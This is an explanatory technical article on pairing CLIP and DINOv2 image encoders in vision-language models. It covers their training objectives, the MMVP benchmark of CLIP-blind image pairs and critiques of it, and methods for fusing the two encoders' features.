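# Combining CLIP and DINO-style image features in vision-language models

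## What contrastive and self-supervised image encoders record

A vision-language model is a language model that also takes images as input. Language models process sequences of vectors, so a separate network, the image encoder, first converts each image into vectors. Most vision-language models use CLIP or a close relative as the encoder. CLIP is a contrastive encoder, trained by matching images with their captions, and encoders of this kind miss some obvious visual differences. Since 2023, researchers have tried to fill these gaps by adding a self-supervised encoder, usually DINOv2, which learned from images without any text. The language model then receives features from both encoders. Whether the second encoder can help depends on what visual information each kind of training leads an encoder to keep.

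### From pixels to an answer

LLaVA-1.5 is an open model that later researchers often use as a starting point. *Comparison Visual Instruction Tuning* (2024) lists its three parts as the CLIP encoder ViT-L/14 at a resolution of 336 pixels, a small two-layer network, and the language model Vicuna 1.5. "ViT" stands for vision transformer, and 14 is the side length, in pixels, of the square patches into which the encoder divides the image. An image of 336 × 336 pixels gives 24 × 24 = 576 patches. Each patch starts as 588 numbers (14 × 14 pixels in three colours). The encoder turns these numbers into a vector, adds a code for the patch's position, and passes all 576 vectors through a stack of layers in which each vector can draw on all the others. The output is 576 patch tokens, one for each patch. Each token describes its patch in context, so the token for a dog's ear can carry information about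 the whole dog. Such encoders usually also have a class token, an extra vector that summarises the image and doesn't correspond to any patch.

The patch tokens do not yet live in the space the language model uses for words. A trained module called the connector maps them there. In *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), which introduced the first LLaVA, the connector was a single matrix:

$$H = W Z$$

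Here $Z$ holds the patch tokens, $W$ is a learned matrix, and $H$ holds one vector per patch token, each with the dimension of the language model's word embeddings. LLaVA-1.5 replaces $W$ with the two-layer network. The language model receives the 576 image vectors and the vectors for the user's question, then generates its answer one token at a time.

Training a vision-language model usually takes two stages, which *Cambrian-1* (Tong, Brown and colleagues, 2024) describes in a broad study of image encoders. The first stage trains only the connector, mostly on captions, and keeps the encoder and the language model frozen. The second trains the connector and the language model together on questions and answers about images, with the encoder still frozen. In one set of comparisons, Tong and colleagues used 1.2 million examples in the first stage and 737,000 in the second. *ViCA* (2026) changes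 how text attends to the image inside the language model but still uses LLaVA-1.5's two stages and its mixture of 665,000 instruction examples. Researchers disagree about whether to unfreeze the encoder in the second stage, and Tong and colleagues note that earlier studies reached different conclusions.

Freezing the encoder matters a good deal in deciding whether to add a second one, because the connector and the language model can amplify or recombine what the patch tokens contain but cannot recover a difference that the encoder dropped. If two pictures yield the same tokens, instruction data cannot teach the model to answer differently about them.

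### Training on captions

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million image-caption pairs from the internet. They first tried training a model to predict the words of each caption, but this was slow, so they switched to the easier task of matching whole captions to images within a batch.

Take a batch of $N$ pairs. The image encoder turns image $i$ into one vector $x_i$, a text encoder turns caption $i$ into one vector $y_i$, and both vectors have length 1, so the product $x_i \cdot y_j$ measures how similar image $i$ is to caption $j$. In the notation of Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, the CLIP loss is

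$$L_{\text{CLIP}} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_j}} + \log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{t\,x_j\cdot y_i}}\right]$$

where $t$ is a learned scale. The first fraction is the probability of the right caption for image $i$ among all captions in the batch, and the second is the probability of the right image for caption $i$ among all images. The loss falls when a true pair scores high relative to its rivals.

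In CLIP's training, a visual detail lowers the loss only if it helps distinguish the image's own caption from the others in the batch. If only one caption mentions a dog, recognizing the dog is enough, and encoding the lawn doesn't help. CLIP's batches held 32,768 pairs, and a batch that size will contain other dogs, so breed and setting also become useful. Larger batches make finer details useful, but only those that captions mention or that correlate with something they mention.

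Suppose photograph A shows a dog facing left, photograph B shows a dog facing right, and both have the caption "a dog on grass". The two captions have the same text vector $y$. If both pairs are in one batch, the probability of each image's own caption is at most one half, because the identical caption is equally probable. For the caption-to-image direction, let $p$ be the probability of image A given the caption, ignoring the rest of the batch. The two loss terms add up to $-\log p - \log(1-p)$, which is smallest at $p = 1/2$, when A and B are equally similar to the caption. The loss would be higher if the dog's direction changed this similarity.

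With 400 million pairs and random batches, though, A and B have only about a one in 12,000 chance of sharing a batch on each pass through the data. Training therefore nearly always pulls A towards $y$ in one batch and B towards the same $y$ in another. A and B may still differ along directions of the vector space that no caption uses, but the loss does not reward this difference.

SigLIP, the contrastive encoder that Zhai and colleagues built, changes the arithmetic. Its loss treats every combination of an image and a caption as a separate yes-or-no decision:

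$$L_{\text{SigLIP}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log \sigma\big(z_{ij}\,(t\,x_i\cdot y_j + b)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $z_{ij}$ is $+1$ for a true pair and $-1$ for any other pair, and $b$ is a learned offset. The offset starts at $-10$ because false pairs far outnumber true ones. No term depends on the rest of the batch, which saves memory. Zhai and colleagues found the sigmoid loss clearly better than CLIP's for batches below about 16,000, with the gap closing as batches grow.

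The outcome for the two dogs is much the same. Image A is labelled "match" with its own caption and "no match" with B's caption, although the two captions are identical. The combined penalty is smallest when the model assigns a match probability of one half. Such labels assume that another image's caption is unrelated, an assumption Zhai and colleagues concede is "usually noisy and imperfect". Encoding which way the dog faces would not improve any term in either loss.

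Both losses also act on one vector per image, whereas a vision-language model reads the patch tokens. The losses train those tokens only indirectly, through what they contribute to that vector. *From Perception to Cognition* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of multimodal models, attributes the weak local detail in early LLaVA models to training that matches whole images with whole texts. The explanation is plausible, but a patch token can hold more than the image vector keeps, so the loss alone does not show how much detail CLIP's tokens contain.

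### Training on images alone

DINO, which Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021), in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, introduced, uses no captions and no labels. Two copies of one network, called student and teacher, look at different crops of the same photograph, and the student learns to reproduce the teacher's output. Scardecchia (2025), in *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images*, sets out the procedure:

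1. The training code cuts two large crops and several small ones from a photograph, and changes each at random with colour shifts, blur and similar distortions.
2. The teacher processes the large crops only. The student processes all of them.
3. Each network turns its output into a probability distribution over a long list of learned categories that have no names.
4. The student's weights move so as to reduce the mismatch between the two distributions.
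5. The teacher receives no gradient. Its weights are a slow moving average of the student's past weights.

With $V$ for the set of all crops, $x_1^g$ and $x_2^g$ for the large ones, $P_t$ and $P_s$ for the teacher's and student's distributions and $H$ for cross-entropy, the loss is

$$L_{\text{DINO}} = \sum_{x \in \{x_1^g,\,x_2^g\}}\;\sum_{x' \in V\setminus\{x\}} H\big(P_t(x),\,P_s(x')\big)$$

A network could meet its training objective by giving the same output for every image. DINO prevents this by subtracting a running average from the teacher's scores and then sharpening the teacher's distribution so that most of the probability falls on a few categories.

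The student must produce the same output for a small crop showing only a paw as the teacher produces for the larger view. This rewards the encoder for learning which parts belong to which wholes. Caron and colleagues observed that the resulting features contain explicit information about object boundaries, although the training used no outlines.

DINOv2, from Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023), in *DINOv2*, keeps this image-level loss, which compares class tokens, and scales training up to 142 million selected images. It adds a loss on individual patches. The code hides some patches of a crop from the student while the teacher sees them all, and the student has to match the teacher's output at each hidden position:

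$$L_{\text{patch}} = -\sum_{i \in \text{hidden}} p_{t,i}\,\log p_{s,i}$$

Each position now has its own target, which CLIP's training never provides. Oquab and colleagues compared training with and without this term. Adding it raised the score of a linear classifier on the features from 44.2 to 47.1 points on ADE20k, a test of labelling each pixel with its object class, but raised ImageNet classification only from 85.3 to 85.8%. As expected, the gain was mainly in the local features. Oquab and colleagues instead trained the medium-sized DINOv2 encoders, including the ViT-L version, to copy the outputs of the largest one, without hiding patches.

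DINOv2 trains without captions, so its crop-matching loss does not pull photographs A and B towards a common point. Another term in its training loss pushes them apart by penalising any image whose features lie very close to those of its nearest neighbour in the batch. Adding this term raised a score for retrieving pictures of particular landmarks from 55.6 to 63.9. This training favours separating similar photographs that CLIP would place together. Such pairs, known as CLIP-blind pairs, were the starting point for fusing the two encoders.

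DINOv2 is trained without text, so its features are not aligned with language. They still distinguish between kinds of objects. A linear classifier on frozen DINOv2 ViT-L/14 features reaches 86.3% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 85.3% for CLIP's ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels. But the classifier needs labelled examples to learn which features correspond to "dog", whereas CLIP can compare an image with the text "dog" directly. In a vision-language model that uses DINOv2, the connector and the language model have to learn that correspondence from scratch. Tong and colleagues give CLIP's prior alignment with language as the reason it became the default encoder.

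Other results from Oquab and colleagues fit this division. Their largest model scored 8.6 points higher than OpenCLIP, an open counterpart of CLIP, at telling species apart in the iNaturalist 2018 photographs. But it scored 78.8% against OpenCLIP's 87.8% on ImageNet-R, which consists of paintings, toys and other renditions of familiar objects. Captions can link a cartoon dog to a photographed one because both captions contain the word "dog", while training on crops of a single photograph provides no such link. The two encoders also learned from different image collections, so the differences in their scores cannot be attributed to the training objective alone.

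### Mirror images

The image-level loss in DINO-style training also teaches the encoder to ignore whatever the random distortions change between two crops, such as colour. This may include the difference between left and right, because the public training code for DINO and DINOv2 flips each crop horizontally with probability 0.5. Radford and colleagues trained CLIP without flips, using a random square crop as the only distortion.

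The code flips each crop independently, so in half of all teacher-student comparisons one network receives the dog facing left and the other receives it facing right. DINOv2's image-level loss trains both to give the same output, so it penalises registering direction, whereas CLIP's loss does not reward it. If photograph B were the exact mirror image of A, DINOv2's image-level loss would push the encoder to treat the two as one picture. When DINOv2 does separate the two dogs, the reason may be the coat, the lawn or the framing.

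Two aspects of the training soften this. First, the patch loss compares student and teacher on the same crop, mirrored or not. To fill in a hidden patch beside the dog's shoulders, the student has to infer from the visible patches whether a head or a back belongs there, so the layout of the animal remains useful. Second, the image-level loss acts on the encoder's features only indirectly, through a small extra network that users discard after training. Scardecchia explains this design as a way to take features from just before the demand for sameness strips information out.

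Measurements suggest that patch tokens retain crude left-right information. *Telling Left from Right* (2023) found that features from DINOv2 and the image generator Stable Diffusion perform much worse when a match between two photographs depends on an object's geometry, such as telling a left paw from a right one. In *When Position Favors the Wrong Part*, Wang (2026) isolated the component of DINOv2's patch features that reverses when the image is mirrored. Fully mirror-blind features would have no such component, and choices between a left and a right eye would be correct 50% of the time. DINOv2 chose correctly in 86.66% of cases when the correct part lay on the same side of the object's outline in both photographs, but in only 19.63% when the sides conflicted. The second score is so far below chance that the features must mostly reflect where a part is in the picture. Across all cases,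 DINOv2 scored 70.66%, and a rule using only horizontal position scored 70.26%.

Further training can extract more information from these features. Wang also tested MARCO, which adds trained adapters and an upsampling stage to DINOv2, and it kept 86.16% accuracy under conflict. In *Unsupervised Pixel-Level Semantic Left-Right Understanding of In-the-Wild Images*, Wang, Weißberg and Bernard (2026) trained a small network to label the left and right halves of objects using features from Stable Diffusion and DINOv3, DINOv2's successor. It worked even on cars and trains, which were absent from the 3D shapes used in training. Because the network used both sets of features, the result doesn't show how much DINOv3 contributed.

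All of these tests concern an object's own left and right parts. Telling which way a dog faces in the picture is easier, at least in a side view, because it only requires knowing whether the head is to the left or right of the tail. An encoder that confuses the left ear with the right could still provide this information if its patch tokens identify the head and tail and record their positions. The flips are therefore a bigger problem for DINOv2's whole-image summary than for the patch tokens that a language model would receive.

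## Image pairs that CLIP cannot tell apart

The case for adding DINOv2 to a vision-language model began with *Eyes Wide Shut?*, in which Tong, Liu and colleagues (2024) collected photographs that CLIP confuses and wrote simple questions about them. Most of the vision-language models they tested in late 2023 scored no better than random guessing. They concluded that CLIP drops visual details and that the language model cannot recover them. The low scores are well documented, but this explanation has held up less well.

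### Finding the pairs

Tong, Liu and colleagues took their images from two large public collections, ImageNet and LAION-Aesthetics. For a pair of images A and B, they computed the cosine similarity of the two CLIP vectors and of the two DINOv2 vectors, using the ViT-L/14 version of each encoder. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. They kept the pairs with

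$$\cos_{\text{CLIP}}(A,B) > 0.95 \quad\text{and}\quad \cos_{\text{DINOv2}}(A,B) < 0.6$$

A CLIP-blind pair is two images whose CLIP vectors lie within about 18° of each other while their DINOv2 vectors are at least 53° apart. The reasoning is that if two plainly different images get almost the same CLIP vector, CLIP must have encoded at least one of them ambiguously. DINOv2 substitutes for human judgment of whether the images are plainly different, because ImageNet's 1.28 million training images alone form more than 800 billion pairs, too many for people to compare.

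The researchers then went through the selected pairs by hand. For each pair, they picked a detail on which the two images differ and wrote a question about it with two possible answers, such as "Is the dog facing left or right?" The resulting benchmark, MMVP (Multimodal Visual Patterns), has 150 pairs and 300 questions, one for each image. The questions are deliberately easy, and four volunteers answered 95.7% of them correctly on average.

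### Scoring by pairs

One MMVP question is whether a butterfly's wings are closer to being open or closed. The model answers it for two photographs, each in a separate session, and gets a point only if it answers "open" for the open wings and "closed" for the closed ones.

Suppose the model answers "open" with probability $p$ for the open-winged butterfly and with probability $q$ for the other. Its chance of earning the point is

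$$p\,(1-q)$$

Guessing means $p = q = 1/2$, which gives 25%. If the model receives the same information from both photographs, $p$ and $q$ are equal, and the score, $p(1-p)$, is at most 25%. If such a model always picks its most probable answer, then $p = q = 1$ or $p = q = 0$, so it scores zero, far below chance, even though half of its individual answers are right.

GPT-4V, OpenAI's vision-language model of the time, scored 38.7%. Google's Gemini also scored above 25%, but LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP, MiniGPT-4 and Google's Bard did not. Tong, Liu and colleagues ran these tests between September and December 2023, so the scores don't describe current systems. They also compared the models' scores with a human score of 95.7%, which counts single questions. Counted by pairs, the human score would be between 91.4%, if every mistake fell in a different pair, and 95.7%, if mistakes always came two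 to a pair. That is still more than 50 points above GPT-4V.

LLaVA-1.5 scored about 25% on MMVP, as random guessing would, but it failed mostly by giving the same answer to both images in a pair. Li, Koh and Du (2025), in *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP*, retested the 7-billion-parameter version after correcting some mislabelled images. It got 61.7% of the questions right but only 25.3% of the pairs, which means that it answered both questions correctly in 38 pairs, one in 109 pairs, and neither in 3 pairs. Each pair uses one two-option question whose correct answer differs between the images, so a model that gets only one right has given the same answer twice. In the 41 pairs where LLaVA-1.5 gave different answers, it had them the right way round 38 times, compared with about half the time for random guessing. It could therefore distinguish about a quarter of the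 pairs quite reliably, and it treated the others as if the two images were the same.

Tong, Liu and colleagues tested whether the order or labels of the options caused GPT-4V's errors. The model scored 40.3% with the two options swapped and 37.3% with the labels changed from (a) and (b) to (1) and (2), both close to the original 38.7%. They inferred that the fault lies in the vision encoder, not in the language model or the alignment between the two. The checks rule out a preference for whichever option comes first, but they cannot rule out a language model that receives the relevant detail and fails to use it, because such a model would also give much the same answers after a swap.

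### Nine patterns and ten encoders

To find out what kinds of detail distinguish the paired images, Tong, Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4 to find general patterns in the questions and options, and it proposed nine. Because GPT-4 worked from the text, the patterns describe what people chose to ask about the selected pairs. The number of patterns does not measure how often CLIP confuses images of each kind.

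They then built a second benchmark, MMVP-VLM, which tests contrastive models without a language model attached. They turned some of the questions into short descriptions and added a few new ones so that each pattern had 15 pairs of images. The model gets two images and two descriptions and has to match both correctly. For each pattern, the table gives the score, in percent, of OpenAI's original CLIP ViT-L/14 at 224 pixels and the best score among the ten contrastive models.

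| Pattern | What the questions ask | CLIP ViT-L/14 | Best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orientation and direction | Which way a dog or a school bus faces | 13.3 | 26.7 |
| Presence of specific features | Whether some element is in the picture | 13.3 | 26.7 |
| State and condition | Whether a flag is blowing or the ground is wet | 20.0 | 73.3 |
| Quantity and count | How many objects there are | 20.0 | 40.0 |
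| Positional and relational context | Where objects are relative to each other | 13.3 | 33.3 |
| Colour and appearance | What colour something is | 53.3 | 66.7 |
| Structural and physical characteristics | How an object is built or shaped | 20.0 | 46.7 |
| Text | What words or symbols appear | 6.7 | 26.7 |
| Viewpoint and perspective | Where the camera was | 13.3 | 53.3 |

The original CLIP averaged 19.3%, below the 25% that guessing would give. The reason is the same as for the butterflies. CLIP assigns description $y_1$ to an image with vector $x$, and not description $y_2$, when

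$$x \cdot (y_1 - y_2) > 0$$

Two images with nearly the same $x$ usually fall on the same side of this line, so CLIP matches both to the same description and scores no point.

The best average was 39.3%, from a ViT-H/14 model trained on data filtered by another network (DFN). Tong, Liu and colleagues concluded that larger models and more data help with only two patterns, colour and state, and leave the other seven unsolved. The scores do show seven weak patterns, but they support the claim about what scale helps less clearly. On colour, the original CLIP already matched 8 of the 15 pairs, and the best models matched 10. On viewpoint, the number rose from 2 to 8, a much larger gain, yet viewpoint counts as unsolved because 8 is still a low score.

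Each pattern has 15 pairs, so one pair changes the score by 6.7 points, and random guessing has a standard deviation of about 11 points. The 336-pixel version of the original CLIP, which LLaVA-1.5 uses, scored 20.0% on colour, while the 224-pixel version scored 53.3%. Higher resolution is unlikely to make an encoder that much worse at colour, so the single-pattern scores are probably quite noisy. The averages over all 135 pairs are less noisy.

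Model size alone explains little of the difference between those averages. The DFN model and MetaCLIP ViT-H/14 both have about 986 million parameters and take images of the same resolution, but the DFN model scored 39.3% and MetaCLIP 25.2%. The largest model in the test, EVA02, had five billion parameters and scored 33.3%. Scores fell at higher resolution, from 37.8% to 37.0% for SigLIP and from 39.3% to 34.8% for the DFN model. How the developers chose their training data seems to matter more than the number of parameters. Some of the improvement over the original CLIP also comes from how the benchmark was built. Its pairs are mostly ones that OpenAI's ViT-L/14 confused, and any other encoder, even one no better overall, will confuse a somewhat different set.

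MMVP-VLM has since become a common yardstick for attempts to repair CLIP by further training, *GenHancer* (2025) among them.

### Whether the weaknesses carry over

If a vision-language model shares its encoder's weaknesses, it should do badly on the same patterns as CLIP. Tong, Liu and colleagues computed the correlation between CLIP's scores and each model's over the nine patterns, where 1 would mean that the two rise and fall in exact proportion.

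| Model | Correlation with CLIP |
|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.87 |
| Bard | 0.79 |
| Gemini | 0.72 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.71 |
| GPT-4V | 0.31 |

LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP both use a CLIP-type encoder, and Tong, Liu and colleagues took the high values as a sign that CLIP's weaknesses carry over to the models built on it.

With only nine points, both correlations are imprecise. By the usual approximation, the 95% interval is about 0.49 to 0.97 for LLaVA-1.5 and −0.45 to 0.81 for GPT-4V. The correlation for LLaVA-1.5 is probably real, but the difference between the two correlations may be due to chance.

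The results for Bard and Gemini are harder to interpret because both are closed systems. Their correlations with CLIP are as high as InstructBLIP's, and Tong, Liu and colleagues suggest that CLIP's limits affect some closed models too. Another possible explanation is that some kinds of question, such as counting objects or reading small print, are harder for every model, whatever its encoder. A vision-language model without a contrastive encoder would make a good control. If its weak patterns also matched CLIP's, question difficulty rather than CLIP's limits would explain the correlation.

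### DINOv2 as the judge

The selection rule also limits what MMVP can show about DINOv2. MMVP contains only image pairs that DINOv2 separates and CLIP does not. It excludes pairs that both encoders confuse, however obvious the difference is to a person, and pairs that only DINOv2 confuses. With hundreds of billions of pairs to choose from, any two encoders that disagree at all will each clearly separate some pairs that the other confuses, so the existence of CLIP-blind pairs does not show that DINOv2 distinguishes images better in general. The rule also favored DINOv2 when researchers used MMVP to score the first models that combined the two encoders.

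The rule requires DINOv2 to separate the two images, but not necessarily by the detail in the question. A person wrote the question about which way a dog faces after looking at the selected pair, and DINOv2 may have separated the two dogs by their coats. An exact mirror pair would be the best test of direction, but DINOv2 was trained with flipped images, so it would probably find the pair too similar to meet the 0.6 threshold, and the pair would be left out of the benchmark.

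*Unveiling Glitches* (2024) repeated the approach, again with DINOv2 as the reference, and listed 14 faults in CLIP's image embeddings, including confusing action with stillness and missing the direction of movement. As in the earlier work, the procedure cannot show whether DINOv2 shares a fault, so it is unclear which of the 14 are specific to CLIP.

The obvious remedy is to search in both directions, and Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Data or Language Supervision*, did so. They trained a CLIP encoder and a DINO encoder from scratch on the same 10 million images, with the same architecture (ViT-B/16) and the same number of passes through the data. Only CLIP received the captions. The two came out about equally good at ImageNet classification, with 65.8% for CLIP and 66.4% for DINO when a linear classifier read their features. Then they collected two sets of pairs:

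$$g_1:\; \cos_{\text{CLIP}} > 0.8,\;\; \cos_{\text{DINO}} < 0.5 \qquad\qquad g_2:\; \cos_{\text{DINO}} > 0.8,\;\; \cos_{\text{CLIP}} < 0.5$$

Image pairs with similar CLIP features but different DINO features share a type of object or a piece of written text but differ in style or setting. Pairs with the reverse pattern share colours and visual style but show different things. This fits the idea that training on captions makes an encoder group images by meaning. The role of colour is a little surprising, because DINO's training randomly shifts the colours of its crops to make colour matter less.

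Liu and colleagues found that DINO's vectors move less than CLIP's when orientation changes, which goes against what MMVP suggests. Orientation is among CLIP's worst patterns on MMVP-VLM, but it might well have been among DINO's on a benchmark built from image pairs that are similar in DINO's features and different in CLIP's. The same controlled encoders also differed at telling car models apart, where a linear classifier reached 74.7% on CLIP's features and 54.1% on DINO's. DINO's features lost more of these visual differences even though it was trained on images alone.

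This carries over only to a limited extent. Liu and colleagues used the original DINO method, which has no loss on individual patches, and trained on far fewer images than were used for DINOv2. They also wrote no questions about their pairs, so their work provides no reverse MMVP for comparing finished models.

*Towards an Explainable Comparison and Alignment of Feature Embeddings* (2025) presents a method for finding groups of images that one encoder places together and another does not. Applied to ImageNet's dog breeds, the method showed that CLIP mostly groups dogs by posture, with one cluster of standing dogs from several breeds, while DINOv2 groups them by breed, whatever their posture. DINOv2 would therefore tend to place a standing dog and a lying dog of the same breed close together, while CLIP would tend to separate them, so MMVP's selection rule would discard the pair. These results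 also indicate that CLIP encodes some information about what a body is doing, at least for dogs, which is in tension with the claim that it confuses action with stillness.

### What nearly identical vectors still hold

So far the argument has granted that a cosine similarity above 0.95 means that CLIP has lost the difference. It need not. The distance between two vectors of length 1 is

$$\lVert x_A - x_B \rVert = \sqrt{2\,(1-\cos\theta)}$$

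and at a cosine of 0.95 this is 0.32, almost a third of the length of the vectors themselves. The question is whether the network that reads the vectors can find the difference.

Suppose that $x_A \cdot (y_1 - y_2)$ is 0.05 and $x_B \cdot (y_1 - y_2)$ is 0.03. Both values are above the fixed threshold of zero in CLIP's matching rule, so CLIP assigns the first description to both images and fails. A trained layer that takes the same vectors as input can separate the images with a threshold of 0.04. A connector and a language model can learn such a threshold.

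Cosine similarity also mixes the detail in question with everything else in the picture. *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP* (2026) points out that two images with opposite labels may share so many other concepts that a high similarity is justified. For example, if two photographs of a dog on grass have the same daylight and framing and differ in only one detail, a good encoder should give them a high cosine similarity. The paper argues that the task is to find the direction in the vector space that matters for the question, and that the distribution of cosine similarities is not a reliable sign that an encoder's image embeddings are faulty.

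Li and colleagues tested this on a real model. The first version of their paper was titled *On Erroneous Agreements of CLIP Image Embeddings*. Erroneous agreements are different images that CLIP encodes alike. They used What'sUp, a benchmark of 820 photographs of household objects in different arrangements, such as a mug to the left of a plate and the same mug to its right. They compared CLIP ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels with LLaVA-1.5-7B, which uses the same image encoder with the same weights. Scores are again for pairs, so guessing gives 25%.

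| What the two photographs differ in | CLIP | LLaVA-1.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Left or right (first set) | 1.9 | 98.1 |
| On or under (first set) | 23.3 | 60.2 |
| Left or right (second set) | 10.8 | 100 |
| In front or behind (second set) | 7.8 | 97.1 |

CLIP chose correctly for both photographs in 1.9% of the pairs and made 49.0% of individual choices correctly, so it matched both photographs to the same caption in about 94% of the pairs. LLaVA-1.5 distinguishes these photographs almost without error, although its only information about the images comes from CLIP. The encoder's output must therefore contain the information needed to distinguish them, even though by the logic of MMVP these are images that CLIP cannot tell apart.

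LLaVA-1.5 does better partly because it reads the patch tokens, while CLIP's matching score, like the similarity in the MMVP search, uses only the summary vector. If one token represents the mug at one position and another represents the plate at a different position, those two tokens are enough to determine which is on the left. Li and colleagues found that patch tokens and the codes for their positions were among the factors that made the difference. More training data alone did not help. When they trained SigLIP further on LLaVA-1.5's own data, which contains about 13,000 examples with phrases such as "on the left", and updated the image encoder as well, its accuracy on individual left-right choices went from 50.0% to 50.5%.

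Li and colleagues also found that the question matters. They converted LLaVA-1.5 into a CLIP-like model by taking the vector at its last output position as a summary of the image and training it with a contrastive loss to match the right caption, with the CLIP encoder still frozen. The model matched 95.1% of the left-right pairs in the first set when it received the question along with the image, and none when it didn't. A single summary computed without the question gives no special weight to left and right, so two images that differ only in that respect get similar summaries. This is relevant to CLIP-blind pairs because Tong, Liu and colleagues found them by comparing summaries that were also computed without a question.

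What'sUp is easier than MMVP, though, because the relation between two separate objects is about the simplest thing patch tokens can convey. The What'sUp result therefore does not show that CLIP keeps every detail MMVP tests. On MMVP, the same converted model scored 30.0% with the question and 9.3% without it, compared with 14.0% for CLIP. The question again made a large difference, but the model still failed on most pairs. CLIP may have dropped the details that distinguish those pairs, or it may have kept them in a form that LLaVA-1.5 did not learn to use in training.

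Some of the shortfall on MMVP comes from the language model. Li and colleagues changed the decoding method of LLaVA-1.5-7B without changing its weights. Their method compares the model's word scores with and without the image and favours the words that the image makes more likely. This raised the model's MMVP score from 25.3% to 31.3%, the same score that Tong, Liu and colleagues had obtained by adding DINOv2 tokens to the larger LLaVA-1.5-13B. The gain is only nine pairs, which is too few to conclude that the two remedies are equally effective. But it does show that CLIP had supplied the information needed for at least some of the pairs that LLaVA-1.5 got wrong.

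Orientation is the pattern that has been tested most directly. In *Why MLLMs Struggle to Determine Object Orientations*, Gopinath, Krishnaswamy and Draper (2026) checked whether the encoder's output contains the missing information. They pasted a round picture of a dog, a lizard or a train onto a background photograph, rotated it through 360 degrees in one-degree steps, and gave the resulting images to LLaVA-1.5 and its successor, LLaVA-1.6. The models could not identify the angle of rotation, but a linear regression on the CLIP patch tokens recovered it with an average error of less than 3°. The same held for the encoders of two newer models, tested with rotated photographs. The researchers conclude that orientation is not lost in the encoder.

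That is convincing for the pictures they used, but the test was easy. They fitted a separate regression for each set of pictures and chose the test angles at random from the same one-degree series, so nearly every test picture was within a degree or two of a training picture. A regression with hundreds of thousands of input values can do well under those conditions if the tokens change smoothly as the patch turns. The result rules out an encoder that ignores rotation, but it doesn't show whether CLIP represents direction in a way that carries over from one dog to the next, as a language model would need to answer MMVP's question about a dog it has never seen.

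## How features from two encoders are joined

Fusion means giving one language model features from two or more image encoders. The encoders process the same image in parallel, and their patch tokens can be combined before the connector, inside it, or only in the language model's input. This choice determines how many tokens the language model processes and how much of each encoder's output is kept.

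Suppose that CLIP ViT-L/14 and DINOv2 ViT-L/14 both receive an image of 224 × 224 pixels. Each divides the image into 16 × 16 = 256 patches and outputs one token of width 1,024 (a list of 1,024 numbers) per patch. The tokens form two tables, $C$ for CLIP and $D$ for DINOv2, whose rows $c_i$ and $d_i$ describe the same patch. In this example, the language model is the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna, whose word vectors have width 4,096. With CLIP alone, a two-layer connector turns $C$ into 256 tokens of that width.

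### Joining the features at each position

The simplest operation is additive mixing (A-MoF), which *Eyes Wide Shut?* introduced together with interleaving. It takes a weighted sum before the connector:

$$F = \alpha C + (1-\alpha) D$$

The number $\alpha$ sets CLIP's share. $F$ has the same shape as $C$, so an ordinary connector can process it, and the language model still receives 256 tokens. The only extra computation is running DINOv2.

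A weighted sum of CLIP and DINOv2 tokens, with weights $\alpha$ and $1-\alpha$, is a crude way to join them. Each encoder learned its own coordinates during training, so the 17th number in a CLIP token is unrelated to the 17th number in a DINOv2 token. Adding them also discards information, because it reduces 2,048 numbers per patch to 1,024. If CLIP's token changes by $\delta$ between two images and DINOv2's changes by $-\alpha\delta/(1-\alpha)$, the sum stays the same. Exact cancellation is unlikely, but the changes may well cancel in part.

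Channel concatenation puts the two vectors end to end, so the connector receives 256 tokens of width 2,048. Its first layer multiplies each by a matrix $W$, which splits into a half for each encoder:

$$W\begin{bmatrix} c_i \\ d_i \end{bmatrix} = W_C\,c_i + W_D\,d_i$$

This is still a sum, but each encoder's features first pass through their own learned matrix. Training can keep the two sets of features separate or combine them, whichever helps. Additive mixing is the special case in which $W_C$ and $W_D$ are the same matrix multiplied by $\alpha$ and $1-\alpha$. If the connector's hidden layer also has width 4,096, concatenation increases the connector's size from about 21 million weights to 25 million. The language model still receives 256 tokens. Eagle, a family of multi-encoder models, uses channel concatenation for this reason.

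### Keeping the tokens separate

Interleaving (I-MoF) gives each encoder its own connector. The connectors turn $C$ and $D$ into two sets of 256 tokens of width 4,096, which then alternate in one sequence of 512:

$$h^C_1,\; h^D_1,\; h^C_2,\; h^D_2,\; \ldots,\; h^C_{256},\; h^D_{256}$$

Appending uses the same 512 tokens but puts all of CLIP's before all of DINOv2's. The order matters because Vicuna, like most language models, lets each token attend only to the tokens before it. With appending, every DINOv2 token can attend to all of CLIP's tokens, but no CLIP token can attend to any of DINOv2's. With interleaving, tokens from both encoders can attend to both encoders' tokens for earlier patches. The two tokens for each patch are also adjacent instead of 256 places apart. In either case, the user's question comes after the image, so its tokens can attend to all 512 image tokens.

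The longer sequence adds far more computation than the second encoder. Each token takes roughly two arithmetic operations per weight. DINOv2 ViT-L has about 0.3 billion weights, so encoding 256 patches takes about 0.15 trillion operations. Passing 256 extra tokens through a 7-billion-parameter language model takes about 3.6 trillion. The second connector has only 21 million weights, so it adds very little computation.

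### Merging by attention

Attention-based designs use learned vectors, called queries, to collect information from the encoders' tokens. A query $q$ compares itself with every token $t_n$ it has access to and takes a weighted average:

$$z = \sum_n w_n V t_n, \qquad w_n = \frac{e^{\,q\cdot K t_n/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_m e^{\,q\cdot K t_m/\sqrt{d}}}$$

$K$ and $V$ are learned matrices and $d$ is the width of the query. The weights $w_n$ are positive and add up to 1. The number of queries determines how many tokens reach the language model, regardless of how many the encoders produce.

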